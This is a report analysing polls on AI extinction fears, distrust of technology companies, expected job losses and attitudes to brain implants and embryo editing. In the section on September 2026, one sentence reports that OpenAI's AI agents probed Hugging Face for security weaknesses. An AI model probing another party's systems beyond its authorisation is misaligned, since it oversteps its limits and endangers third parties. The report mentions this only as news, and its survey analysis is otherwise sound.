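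In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", in the wording Roser reports. They do not necessarily expect a catastrophe, since a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be very concerned. When YouGov asked Americans in March 2026 about a technology that "will cause the end of the human race", only 41% were at least somewhat concerned, even though the question covered every technology, not only AI. The polls also differed in timing and method, but much of the 32-point gap probably comes from the difference between "could potentially" and "will".

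In YouGov's results, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as in the public as a whole. This is evidence against the idea that people fear technology only because they know it from films.

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, asking them to estimate the danger that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one and 22% little or none. Futurism's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) exaggerates this result in its headline, since many in that majority saw only a moderate risk.

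In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

### Whether opinion moved in September 2026

These polls followed an unusual series of warnings. That month, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI's AI agents had probed for security weaknesses in Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Even if opinion had changed sharply that month, it would be hard to know which event caused the change.

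The best available comparison shows little change. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% of Americans said in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September. The share expecting more good stayed the same. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March, and two polls of that size could differ by nearly four points by chance alone. So the warnings could have had a small effect that the polls didn't detect. A large effect is unlikely, unless something else made people more positive at the same time.

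But the question was about daily life, and the industry's leaders were warning about much larger dangers. Someone could become more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to be useful at work next year. Half of respondents to the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings about human extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful. Most Americans distrust these leaders, so apparently many of those who do still think the warnings are sincere.

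Some evidence suggests that concern about AI was growing, but it doesn't show that the September warnings started the rise. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. In 2025, it had already found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. If concern was already rising, a higher figure after the September warnings doesn't show that the warnings contributed to it.

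Many Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the leaders announced the same conclusion. In May 2026, 71% held this view, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing if pollsters had asked the same question several times before the warnings, which would reveal any existing trend. Daily interviews would also help, because they could show whether opinion changed abruptly on the day of an announcement. But even a sudden change could have another cause if several things happened that day. An experiment with Amodei's essay would avoid that problem, but it would test only the essay, not the weeks of news coverage and argument that followed it.

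### Whether fiction causes the fear

Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association survey, taken long before chatbots became popular, in which 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Few people had any experience of advanced AI, so films are a plausible source of some of that fear. But scientists and businesspeople had also been warning about AI in the news, and the survey doesn't show how much of the fear came from each.

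*The Terminator* was nearly 40 years old when American concern about AI jumped by 14 points in eight months. Films that had been around for decades can't explain such a sudden change by themselves, though they may have influenced how people interpreted ChatGPT when it arrived.

Political differences are also hard to explain by exposure to stories and warnings alone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two groups probably haven't watched films different enough to explain this, and both could hear the industry's warnings. Perhaps conservatives paid more attention to Donald Trump, who has dismissed the danger, or liberals became more worried because he was in charge of regulating AI.

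The typical film villain is a machine that acts on its own, but more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought misinformation and job losses were more likely than catastrophe. This also suggests that fiction is more likely to give people images and words for fears that have other sources than to create most of the fear. Fiction may still matter more for particular groups, such as the devoted fans in Young and Carpenter's study.

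A stronger test would randomly assign people to watch either a film about dangerous AI or an equally frightening film about something else, then ask for their views of AI several weeks later. Comparing the two groups would show whether people were reacting to the subject or just to being scared. But the experiment would measure only the effect of one film on people who had already seen many others. Cultivation theory is about the combined effect of all those films, and researchers cannot randomly assign the films people grow up with.

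## Who controls the technology and who gains from it

Many people may object mainly to the companies that own AI, or to an economy in which they expect others to get the gains, rather than to AI itself. The evidence partly supports this explanation. People who distrust corporations worry more about AI, and a growing majority of Americans expect it to destroy jobs. But nearly all the evidence on distrust of owners is correlational, and many Europeans approve of science and technology even though they think the benefits go mostly to the well-off.

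### Why people judge those in charge

Few people can work out how likely an AI system is to leak their data or misjudge their loan application, and even people with that knowledge have little power to prevent it. They depend on whoever runs the system. In a 2021 review, the psychologist Michael Siegrist described trust as a willingness to let someone else control a risk to oneself. Most people also depend on others to control the risks of nuclear power and gene technology. Their trust in the people who manage these risks is related to what they think of those people's values, which they can judge without knowing any physics or biology.

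Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, apply this reasoning to AI and add that people have less choice about AI than they had about earlier devices. Someone who dislikes laptops doesn't have to buy one, but a bank's customers can't decide whether the bank uses AI. Companies and governments make many of these decisions, so people have good reason to care about their motives.

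This account assumes that people decide whether they trust a company before they judge its technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon's work on GM food suggests that people can also trust regulators because they already find the food acceptable.

### What corporate distrust predicts

Schepman and Rodway measured attitudes with a questionnaire of 20 statements about AI. Twelve are positive, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and eight are negative, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". People rate each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers score the two sets separately.

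In July 2021, they gave the questionnaire to 300 British adults recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website. To measure corporate distrust, they used an existing set of 13 statements about companies in general, such as "Corporations are driven by greed". The average score was 3.85 out of 5, so the typical participant was quite distrustful. Six other statements measured trust in people in general. Participants also answered questions about their personality, age, gender, education and computer skills.

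The table shows the clearest links with attitudes to AI. Each figure is how much more or less favourable people were, in standard deviations, if they scored one standard deviation higher on the trait but were alike on the other measures. Higher scores on both scales mean a more favourable view of AI, so a high score on the negative statements means fewer worries.

| | Positive statements | Negative statements |
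|---|---|---|
| Corporate distrust | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Trust in people in general | 0.16 | no clear link |
| Extraversion | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| Age | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| Computer expertise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | no clear link | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness | no clear link | 0.13 |

Corporate distrust was the best single predictor of worries about AI, but it predicted hopes less strongly than age and extraversion did. Together, the two trust measures explained about 10% of the variation in worries and 5% of the variation in hopes, beyond what personality and background explained. That is more than conspiracy mentality added in Stein and colleagues' study, but it leaves most of the disagreement about AI unexplained.

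Participants who trusted other people more tended to have greater hopes for AI, but trust had no clear link with their worries about it. Schepman and Rodway suggest that people credit AI's benefits to the individuals who build it and blame its drawbacks on corporations. This is a guess, since they didn't ask participants whom they credited or blamed.

Part of the link between distrust and worry arises because two of the eight negative statements in the questionnaire are that organisations use AI unethically and that AI is used to spy on people. Anyone who distrusts corporations is likely to agree with both. But this overlap probably can't explain the whole result. For each extra point of corporate distrust, people's average score on the negative statements was 0.31 points less favourable. If the scores for the two overlapping statements each fell by half a point, the other six would still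 have to fall by about 0.25 points on average to produce that difference.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. They would agree both that corporations are greedy and that AI is sinister, which would strengthen the link between distrust and worry. They would also agree that AI is exciting, which would weaken the link between distrust and low hopes. This tendency could therefore account for some of the difference between −0.32 and −0.16.

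The study's positive statements cover willingness to use AI, for instance at work, but the researchers didn't measure whether people used it or which laws they wanted. The participants were young, with an average age of 33, and took part more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Because they answered all the questions in one sitting, the results can't show whether distrust came first.

### Trust in businesses that use AI

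In *Support for Businesses' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Tam, Kim and Gong (2025) asked Australians about companies' use of AI rather than about companies in general. The survey firm Qualtrics recruited a sample that matched the Australian population by age and gender, and the researchers analysed 420 people's answers from September 2024. They measured trust and distrust separately, on the theory that distrust is an active expectation of harm and not just a lack of trust. One trust statement was that businesses promote their customers' benefits as well as their own when they use AI, and one distrust statement was that businesses use AI in a deceptive and fraudulent way.

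Trust strongly predicted how useful people thought AI products were. A one standard deviation increase in trust went with a 0.72 standard deviation increase in perceived benefits, while the same increase in distrust went with a decrease of only 0.08. This looks like the opposite of the British result, in which distrust mattered most, but in both studies the links were strongest between sets of statements worded in the same direction. Trust and benefits are both favourable, and greed and sinister machines are both unfavourable. A habit of agreeing with statements would produce this pattern in both countries.

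The Australian answers show another sign of the same habit. Average agreement was about 3.2 for the trust statements and 3.3 for the distrust statements, although the two sets nearly contradict each other. Some people may have mixed views about business, but others probably clicked "agree" without thinking about the statements.

Tam and colleagues also asked people what businesses should use AI for, and the answers give some support to the idea that people care who gains. Reducing waste scored highest, averaging 3.72, and improving product quality averaged 3.61. Maximizing profits averaged 3.32, and gathering customers' data averaged 3.20, even though respondents were told that the data would improve services. The differences are modest, and people still leaned toward accepting profit as a purpose.

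### Separating the owner from the technology

An experiment could show whether ownership itself changes people's views of AI. Researchers would describe an AI system with the same abilities and risks to all participants, but tell some, chosen at random, that it belonged to a large technology company and others that it belonged to a university or a public hospital. Neither the British nor the Australian study did this.

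In a 2018 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI. Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military, and the least in Facebook. Confidence therefore depended on the developer, but respondents may have imagined a different technology for each one, such as a medical tool for the university and an advertising system for Facebook.

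Trusting a company doesn't mean trusting every way it uses AI. Tam and colleagues cite 2023 research by Frank and colleagues, who found that people trusted a company's adoption of AI less when the system made decisions entirely on its own, even if they trusted the company.

### The decline of trust in technology companies

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*, the share of Americans who said technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in July 2019, while the share who said they had a negative effect rose from 17% to 33%. In 2018, 55% thought technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought social media sites probably censored political views they disliked.

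In a January 2024 Pew survey covered by Construction Reporter's *Americans Unhappy with Corporations and Banks*, between 53% and 59% of Americans viewed technology companies positively. This looks like a small recovery but may not be one, because Pew seems to have two series on this question. The 2019 survey put positive views among Republicans at 44%, while Pew Research Center's *Republicans grow more critical of big corporations, banks, other institutions* (2021) gives 58% for what should be the same year. Figures from one series therefore can't safely be used to extend the other.

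Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies fell from 32% in 2020 to 20% in June 2026, the lowest in Gallup's series. The share with very little or no confidence rose from 32% to 41% in the past year, and no other institution in the survey had a comparable rise.

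General disillusionment can't explain all of this. Average confidence in 14 long-tracked institutions, from Congress to the medical system, was 27% in both 2022 and 2026. Americans haven't turned against all private business either, since 67% have confidence in small business. In the full results from Gallup (2026), 20% have confidence in large technology companies, now close to the 17% for big business. In Pew's January 2024 survey, technology companies were still far more popular than large corporations, which only 29% of people viewed positively. The two questions differ, but Americans seem to be losing the belief that technology companies are better than ordinary big business.

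Distrust of technology companies may have made people readier to fear a powerful new product like AI, but it doesn't explain why their fear rose when it did. Positive views of these companies had already fallen sharply by 2019, but concern about AI didn't jump until 2023. The two did rise together in the last year, when distrust grew by nine points and the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good grew by eight.

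Falling trust between people doesn't explain it either. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from 55% in February 2025 to 46% that November. Excitement about AI hardly changed, though it should have fallen too if hopes depend on this kind of trust.

Differences between the political parties are better evidence for the ownership explanation. In 2019, Democrats were ten points more likely than Republicans to think that technology companies were good for the country, and over the next two years Republicans' views worsened while Democrats' improved. Republicans were also more worried than Democrats about AI in 2021 and 2023. Technology companies now have a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats (Harris Poll, 2026), and Democrats are now more worried about AI.

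We would expect this if people's opinion of the owners affected their opinion of the technology, but politics could also be influencing both. The Harris Poll attributes Republicans' trust in AI companies partly to the Trump administration's support for AI, which could have improved their view of both the companies and the technology. The poll links Democrats' scepticism to job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. These are objections to who controls AI and who gains from it, not to what it can do.

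### Confidence in companies and the government

Most Americans doubt both the companies that make AI and the government that is supposed to regulate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares figures from Pew's February 2026 survey with those from August 2024.

| Little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% |
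| In the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |
| In the government, among Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In the government, among Republicans | 70% | 61% |

Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the companies, and 5% had that much confidence in the government. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected AI to make it more secure.

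Confidence in the government as a regulator depends heavily on who is in power. Republicans overtook Democrats in confidence after Donald Trump replaced a Democratic president between the two surveys. There was no meaningful difference between the parties' confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them. The national figure stayed at 59% because the parties moved in opposite directions.

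Together, the two national figures mean that at least 26% of adults lack confidence in both the companies and the government. Moving control of AI from one to the other would do little to reassure them. They may also have a low opinion of the people who would write the rules. In Pew Research Center's November 2025 survey, 62% of Americans thought that most or all elected officials had run for office to make a lot of money, and 18% thought that most or all had wanted to serve the public. Pew also found that 75% thought powerful people understood the daily problems of people like them poorly or not at all.

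Distrust of business is less widespread than the American figures suggest. Across the 28 countries in its latest survey, Edelman found that 64% of people trusted business, 53% trusted government, and business was the only institution people saw as both competent and ethical. These findings call for some caution because Edelman makes its money advising companies, though the survey also includes many findings that are unwelcome to its clients. People could also trust business in general, with a local employer in mind, and still distrust a handful of AI companies.

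### Regained trust in biotechnology

Europeans regained their trust in the biotechnology industry between 1999 and 2010, along with much of their optimism about biotechnology. Trust in American technology companies has not recovered in the same way in Gallup's polling series.

But the European case also shows that regaining trust may achieve little. GM food stayed unpopular even as trust in the companies selling it returned, so many Europeans apparently objected to the food itself. Some objections to AI are probably similar. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide whether to kill a person won't change their mind because an honest company built the machine.

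### Growth without jobs

People who completely trusted the owners of AI could still oppose the technology if they expected it to make them worse off. A machine that lets a company produce the same goods with half the staff makes the economy more productive. The company's shareholders gain, and its customers may gain if prices fall, but the workers who lose their jobs gain only if they find equally good work or the government compensates them.

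Many Americans seem to expect this kind of outcome. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an online poll of more than 7,300 people, conducted by Axios and the polling company CivicScience in October 2026. People who thought AI would bring faster economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but people who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by about 30 points. Growth was the only one of the poll's six subjects on which positive answers led. A general dislike of AI would have produced a negative answer on growth too, so many people evidently distinguish between the size of the gains and who will get them.

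Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. Comparing these results with Pew's figures on general concern about AI by age group gives some idea of whether the two are connected.

| | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Change | Change in share more concerned than excited |
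|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| Ages 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| Ages 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |
| Ages 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |

Age groups whose fears for jobs grew more also had larger increases in concern about AI. With only four groups, the rankings on the two measures would match by chance about one time in 24, so this is only suggestive. Young people have the most years of work ahead of them, and in an August 2026 poll of young adults by Axios and Generation Lab, more than a quarter said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

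Fear of job losses does not fully explain concern about AI. People aged 50 to 64 became a little more likely to expect job losses but much less concerned about AI. Adults aged 65 and over are the least likely to expect job losses and the most likely to be mainly concerned about AI, perhaps because many have retired and worry about other things, such as scams.

Poorer people are more likely to expect to lose out from AI. Edelman found that 54% of people on low incomes and 44% of those on middle incomes expected generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to leave them behind without giving them any real advantage. People on high incomes also trust institutions more than people on low incomes do, and across the countries Edelman surveyed, that gap grew from 6 points in 2012 to 15 points in 2026. In the United States, it was 29 points. People who lost out in earlier economic changes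 have reason to doubt that those in charge will share the gains from the next one.

### Whether inequality makes people fear machines

Losing a good job in a very unequal country can mean a long fall in income and status, so people there might be more afraid of anything that could disrupt work. Shoss and Ciarlante tested this idea in *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, using face-to-face interviews with 13,294 working people from all 28 countries then in the EU. The interviews came from the March 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the surveys in which Gnambs and Appel found Europeans becoming less comfortable with robots at work.

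The researchers combined answers to two statements, that robots and AI steal people's jobs and that they will destroy more jobs than they create. Agreement averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, so most workers were already pessimistic in 2017. The researchers measured inequality by each country's 2016 Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 100 if one household has all of it.

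The study's statistical model accounted for the grouping of workers by country. This matters because inequality is measured for a whole country, so even thousands of interviews in one country provide only one case for testing its effect, and the study has 28. The model also adjusted for national income per person and for workers' age, gender, education, politics and technical skills. Because it also adjusted for whether workers thought a robot could do their own job, the results concern fears for jobs in general.

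Workers in more unequal countries were more worried. Each extra point on the Gini coefficient was associated with a 0.03-point increase in perceived threat. If there were no link, a result that strong would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time. A ten-point difference in Gini, which is larger than the gap between most pairs of EU countries, predicts a difference in perceived threat of about 0.3 points, or roughly two-fifths of a standard deviation. Perceived threat was also clearly linked to a broader measure of inequality that includes health and education, but it was not significantly linked to gender inequality.

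That is a noticeable difference between countries, but about 90% of the variation in these fears was between people in the same country. Within countries, workers who considered social inequality an important problem were somewhat more likely to see machines as a threat.

Shoss and Ciarlante also checked whether inequality was linked to more worry mainly among workers in lower social classes. Workers who placed themselves in a higher class were less worried overall, by 0.08 points for each step on a five-step scale. But inequality was associated with about the same increase in worry at every level. This fits the theory that in an unequal country even well-off people worry about falling to a lower class.

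The main weakness is that unequal countries differ from equal ones in other ways. The model adjusted for national income but not for unemployment, corruption or the generosity of welfare benefits, any of which could make people both distrustful and afraid for their jobs. An earlier study by Dekker and colleagues found mostly weak and inconsistent links between fear of robots and both economic conditions and welfare protection. That makes those two explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Following the same countries as their inequality rose or fell would be a better test than comparing them in a single month.

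Fearing for jobs is also different from rejecting AI, though the two seem to go together. Vu and Lim analysed the same Eurobarometer survey and found that people who expected machines to destroy jobs were less accepting of AI and robots.

### Fairness and approval

People can think a technology is unfair and still approve of it. In the European Commission's 2024 survey, 61% of EU citizens said that science and technology mostly help people who are already better off, and 83% said that the overall influence of science and technology was positive. At least 44% must therefore have held both opinions. Perhaps many respondents reasoned that a technology can be good even if it favors the rich, as a vaccine can be when it reaches rich patients first.

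In 2010, fairness also seemed to affect Europeans' support for nanotechnology less than safety did, but few of them knew enough about it to say who would profit. AI companies are famous, and their owners are among the richest people in the world, so fairness could easily matter more to people's support for AI.

In Pew Research Center's November 2025 survey, 50% of Americans said that the economic system was not too fair or not at all fair, and 13% said that it was very or extremely fair. In the same survey, 58% said that the increased use of AI in daily life was bad for society, up from 52% in April 2024. These national totals don't show whether the people who find the economy unfair are also the ones who dislike AI, but Pew put both questions to the same 10,357 people, so researchers could use its data to check.

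Concern about inequality has grown much less than concern about AI. In July 2021, 44% of Americans called economic inequality a very big problem, and in November 2025, 47% did. If worry about distribution is behind the growing unease about AI, it must be worry about what AI in particular will do to jobs and incomes, rather than about inequality in general.

### Using the products of distrusted companies

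A sceptic could reply that people don't act as if they mind who owns AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of American adults used chatbots, nearly all of which come from large technology companies or start-ups with billions of dollars in funding. Among users, 61% said chatbots made them more productive and 9% said less productive. Yet 59% of all adults had little or no confidence in the companies. At least 8% of adults must therefore use chatbots despite lacking that confidence. If distrust made no difference to use, the share would be about 29%.

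The popularity of older products strengthens the objection. Most Americans told YouGov that computers and smartphones had been good for society, though some of the companies that sell them also make AI. Corporate ownership alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to turn people against a technology.

People may use a product even if they disapprove of how a company runs it, because using it is a private decision and approval is a judgement about society. An office worker who distrusts OpenAI doesn't weaken the company by refusing to use ChatGPT, and may fall behind colleagues who use it. Among employed Americans, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, and some may feel they have little choice. The Australian study also suggests that the two judgements are separate. Once Tam and colleagues accounted for people's general attitude to businesses that use AI, approval of how those businesses used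 it had no clear link with intending to buy from them.

This reply works for chatbots but not for smartphones, which people praise as well as use. A better answer for smartphones is that ownership and control are different. Apple makes the phone, but the person who buys it largely decides what to do with it. A social media company, however, decides what its users see, and an employer decides whether to replace staff with AI. In the YouGov survey, Americans were much more positive about computers and smartphones than about social media and AI. That ranking would fit if people mainly object to technology that lets somebody else make decisions about their lives, though other differences between these products, such as their effects on children or on the news, could also explain it.

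## Willingness to accept human enhancement

Most Americans would refuse a brain implant that made them think faster, but most support implants that help paralysed people move. Their reluctance seems to depend less on pessimism about the future, which should make them wary of both, than on what a technology is for, whether they can undo it, and whether they think it interferes with nature or God's plan.

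### The technologies

A brain implant is a device that a surgeon places in the brain to read or stimulate nerve cells. Some people with Parkinson's disease already have one to control their tremors. In 2024 Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, announced its first implant in a human. According to Pew Research Center, the chip is meant to let people use phones and computers by thinking. Pollsters mostly ask about a more distant possibility, a chip that would make a healthy person's mind work better.

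Editing an embryo's genes changes DNA that the child can pass on to later generations. Making gene-edited babies is illegal, but the New York startup Origin Genomics is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

In embryo selection, parents choose among embryos without changing their DNA. In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can test a few cells from each before the parents choose. Companies now offer scores that combine the small effects of many genes to estimate a future child's risk of conditions such as heart disease or depression.

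Some enhancements are already common. Healthy people take modafinil (a sleep disorder drug) or Ritalin (an attention disorder drug) to help them concentrate. Mind uploading, by contrast, is only a thought experiment, which psychologists use to study how people react to an extreme change.

The line between treatment and enhancement is blurry. Pew counts editing an embryo to lower its risk of disease as enhancement, because the baby might have been healthy anyway. But vaccines also protect healthy people from disease, and most people think of them as ordinary medicine.

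### American answers since 2014

In 2014, 26% of Americans told Pew they would get a brain implant to improve their memory or mental capacity, and 72% said they would not. The economics blog Conversable Economist notes that even more, 78%, would not eat lab-grown meat. So people can be reluctant to try a new technology even if it doesn't involve surgery or change their abilities.

Pew has since run two longer surveys on enhancement. *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac, 2016) reports answers from 4,726 adults. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, a random subset of whom answered the questions on enhancement.

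| Share of US adults | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want a brain chip | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want a brain chip | 66% | 78% |
| Would want gene editing for their baby | 48% | 48% |
| Would not want gene editing for their baby | 50% | 49% |
| Say brain chips are "meddling with nature" | 51% | 63% |
| Say gene editing for babies is "meddling with nature" | 46% | 52% |

Interest in brain chips fell by 12 points between 2016 and 2021, but some of the fall may be due to a change in the question's wording. The 2016 question described a chip that gave people "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". The 2021 question described one that let them process information "far more quickly and accurately", which sounds more extreme. Funk and colleagues found that people dislike extreme changes. In their survey, 47% thought synthetic blood that makes people stronger and faster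 was appropriate if it brought people up to their own peak, but only 28% did if it took them far beyond any known human.

Interest in gene editing didn't change, so Americans can't have turned against every kind of enhancement. But they became more likely to describe both technologies as meddling with nature, which may be a real change in attitude.

Newer polls use different questions. In a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 countries and territories, 20% of respondents said they would consider a brain chip (25% of men and 15% of women). Considering a chip is weaker than wanting one, so the result doesn't suggest much enthusiasm.

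People seem more open to devices that don't require surgery. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* reports a 2026 survey of 500 American consumers, in which 39% were interested in such devices for sleep, focus or mood. On a separate question, 29% said they would use devices controlled by thought. Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, is a venture capital firm, and investors have an interest in finding customers for new products.

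### Whether European optimism has grown

Europeans look much keener on enhancement. In 2010, the European Commission found that 59% expected "brain and cognitive enhancement" to have a positive effect on life over the next 20 years. Another 11% expected no effect, 11% expected a negative effect and 20% didn't know. That gives an index of optimism of 59, compared with 41 for biotechnology. In the same survey, 56% approved of research to enhance human performance, compared with 68% for stem cell research. As with medical research, approval depended on good oversight.

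In 2024, 73% of EU citizens expected brain enhancement to have a positive effect, two points more than in 2021, according to the European Commission. Much or all of the apparent 14-point rise since 2010, when the figure was 59%, may come from people forming an opinion. Only 81% had one in 2010, and 73% of them were already optimistic.

The 2024 figure includes undecided respondents, however, so a fair comparison would exclude them too. If 5% had no opinion in 2024, for example, optimists would make up 77% of the rest, four points more than in 2010. The number of optimists has probably grown, but the balance of opinion may have barely changed.

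Adding a "very positive" answer to the scale may also have raised the 2024 figure, because offering more than one positive answer may attract people with only mild hopes. The EU's membership also changed between the surveys, with Croatia joining and Britain leaving.

It is also unclear what people imagine when they hear "brain and cognitive enhancement". Someone thinking of a treatment for dementia could reasonably be optimistic without wanting healthy people to have brain surgery. The European figures are therefore weak evidence that Europeans would accept the implants that Americans reject.

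### Approving for society and refusing for oneself

A person can expect brain enhancement to improve life and still refuse it. In 2021, 59% of Americans thought widespread use of brain chips would lead to innovation and problem-solving. If a scientist with a chip discovered a new drug, everyone could benefit, but only the scientist would have risked the surgery.

People may also like the goal but dislike the method. Rainie and colleagues asked about techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, without specifying the method. The idea at least somewhat excited 47% of Americans, but only 20% wanted a chip that would do this for them. The questions differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that many people don't object to greater intelligence itself.

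Approval of a device and willingness to use it can be closer than they first appear. Only 13% of Americans thought widespread use of brain chips would be a good idea for society, while 20% wanted one themselves. But 31% were unsure about the effect on society, and the question about wanting a chip had no such option. Excluding the unsure respondents, 19% thought brain chips would be good for society, almost the same as the share who wanted one.

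Results were different for robotic exoskeletons, powered frames that help workers lift heavy objects. Among people who took a side, 58% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 45% of all adults wanted one. Many people have no heavy objects to lift, so they could approve of exoskeletons without wanting one.

People may also accept an enhancement that they wish didn't exist. A parent might wish that nobody could edit embryos but feel unable to refuse if every other child in the class had an advantage. In 2021, 73% of Americans thought most parents would feel pressure to use gene editing if it became widespread, and 60% expected similar pressure to get a brain chip.

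### Treatment and enhancement

How people judge a technology depends heavily on its purpose. Although only 13% of Americans thought brain chips for faster thinking would be good for society, 77% favoured chips that would help paralysed people move. 71% favoured gene editing to treat a disease that a person already has, but 74% opposed using it to make a baby more attractive.

People make a similar distinction when they judge embryo selection in general terms. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for the risk of certain health conditions, but only about a third approved of screening for traits unrelated to disease.

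The distinction seems to weaken when people have to choose between embryos. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

This result makes it harder to argue that people have a firm moral objection to choosing a child's abilities. But avoiding a risk of low intelligence isn't the same as trying to produce a genius, and many people may see low intelligence as close to a medical problem. Choosing an embryo also doesn't change its DNA, so someone could do it and still oppose gene editing.

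The 61% is much higher than Harvard's figure of about a third, but the difference doesn't show that opinion changed. Being willing to use a test is different from approving of it, especially for parents who expect others to use it.

### Nature and religion

Religious people are much less willing to accept enhancement. In a 2016 Pew survey, 34% of Americans with high religious commitment wanted gene editing for their baby, compared with 63% of those with low commitment. For brain chips, the figures were 24% and 44%. Pew measured commitment by how important religion was to people and how often they prayed and attended services. The differences in views remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender, race and education.

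People's explanations also suggest that religion matters. Among the 30% who thought gene editing for babies was morally unacceptable, 34% said it would change God's plan, and another 26% said it disrupted nature or crossed a line. Only 9% mentioned misuse or bad motives. Some people objected to brain chips because they resembled the "mark of the beast", a sign of allegiance to evil in the Book of Revelation.

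But religion can't be the whole explanation, since most people with low religious commitment didn't want a brain chip either. It also doesn't explain why more Americans came to see brain chips as meddling with nature, because that view became more common at every level of commitment between 2016 and 2021. It rose from 65% to 81% among the most religious and from 36% to 50% among the least religious.

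Objections to a technology as unnatural can fade once people see it work. Most Americans opposed IVF in a 1969 Harris poll, according to researchers quoted by BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, more than 60% supported IVF and would consider using it. In the researchers' own recent survey, only 6% thought it morally wrong.

IVF helped infertile couples have the children they badly wanted, and people could see that the first baby was healthy. A brain chip for healthy people might never have such an obvious benefit. European opposition to GM food shows that people can be familiar with a technology and still feel that it is unnatural.

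### Safety and permanence

Many people expect companies or doctors to use enhancements too soon. In 2021, 78% of Americans thought that brain chips would come into use before anyone fully understood their health effects. About half expected hackers to access people's information "a lot" of the time, and about half expected unwanted changes to the brain equally often. Most wanted stricter tests than medical devices have to pass today.

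People view brain chips more favourably when the effects are reversible. In 2016, 51% said a permanent brain chip would be less acceptable, while 8% said it would be more acceptable. In 2021, 59% said chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same if no surgery were necessary. These answers don't show that a majority would accept a chip under those conditions, because someone who strongly opposes chips might find a reversible one only slightly less bad.

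Permanence bothered people less when they considered gene editing, with 37% saying it would make the technology less acceptable and 19% saying it would make it more acceptable. That makes sense, because parents who want to protect a child from disease would want the protection to last. But the child can't consent to the change. In 2021, 53% of Americans said gene editing would be more acceptable if doctors used it only on adults, who could give consent, and 48% said it would be more acceptable if later generations didn't inherit the changes.

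Fear about safety doesn't seem to explain why people prefer some enhancements to others. In 2016, this fear was almost equally common for three technologies that differed in popularity.

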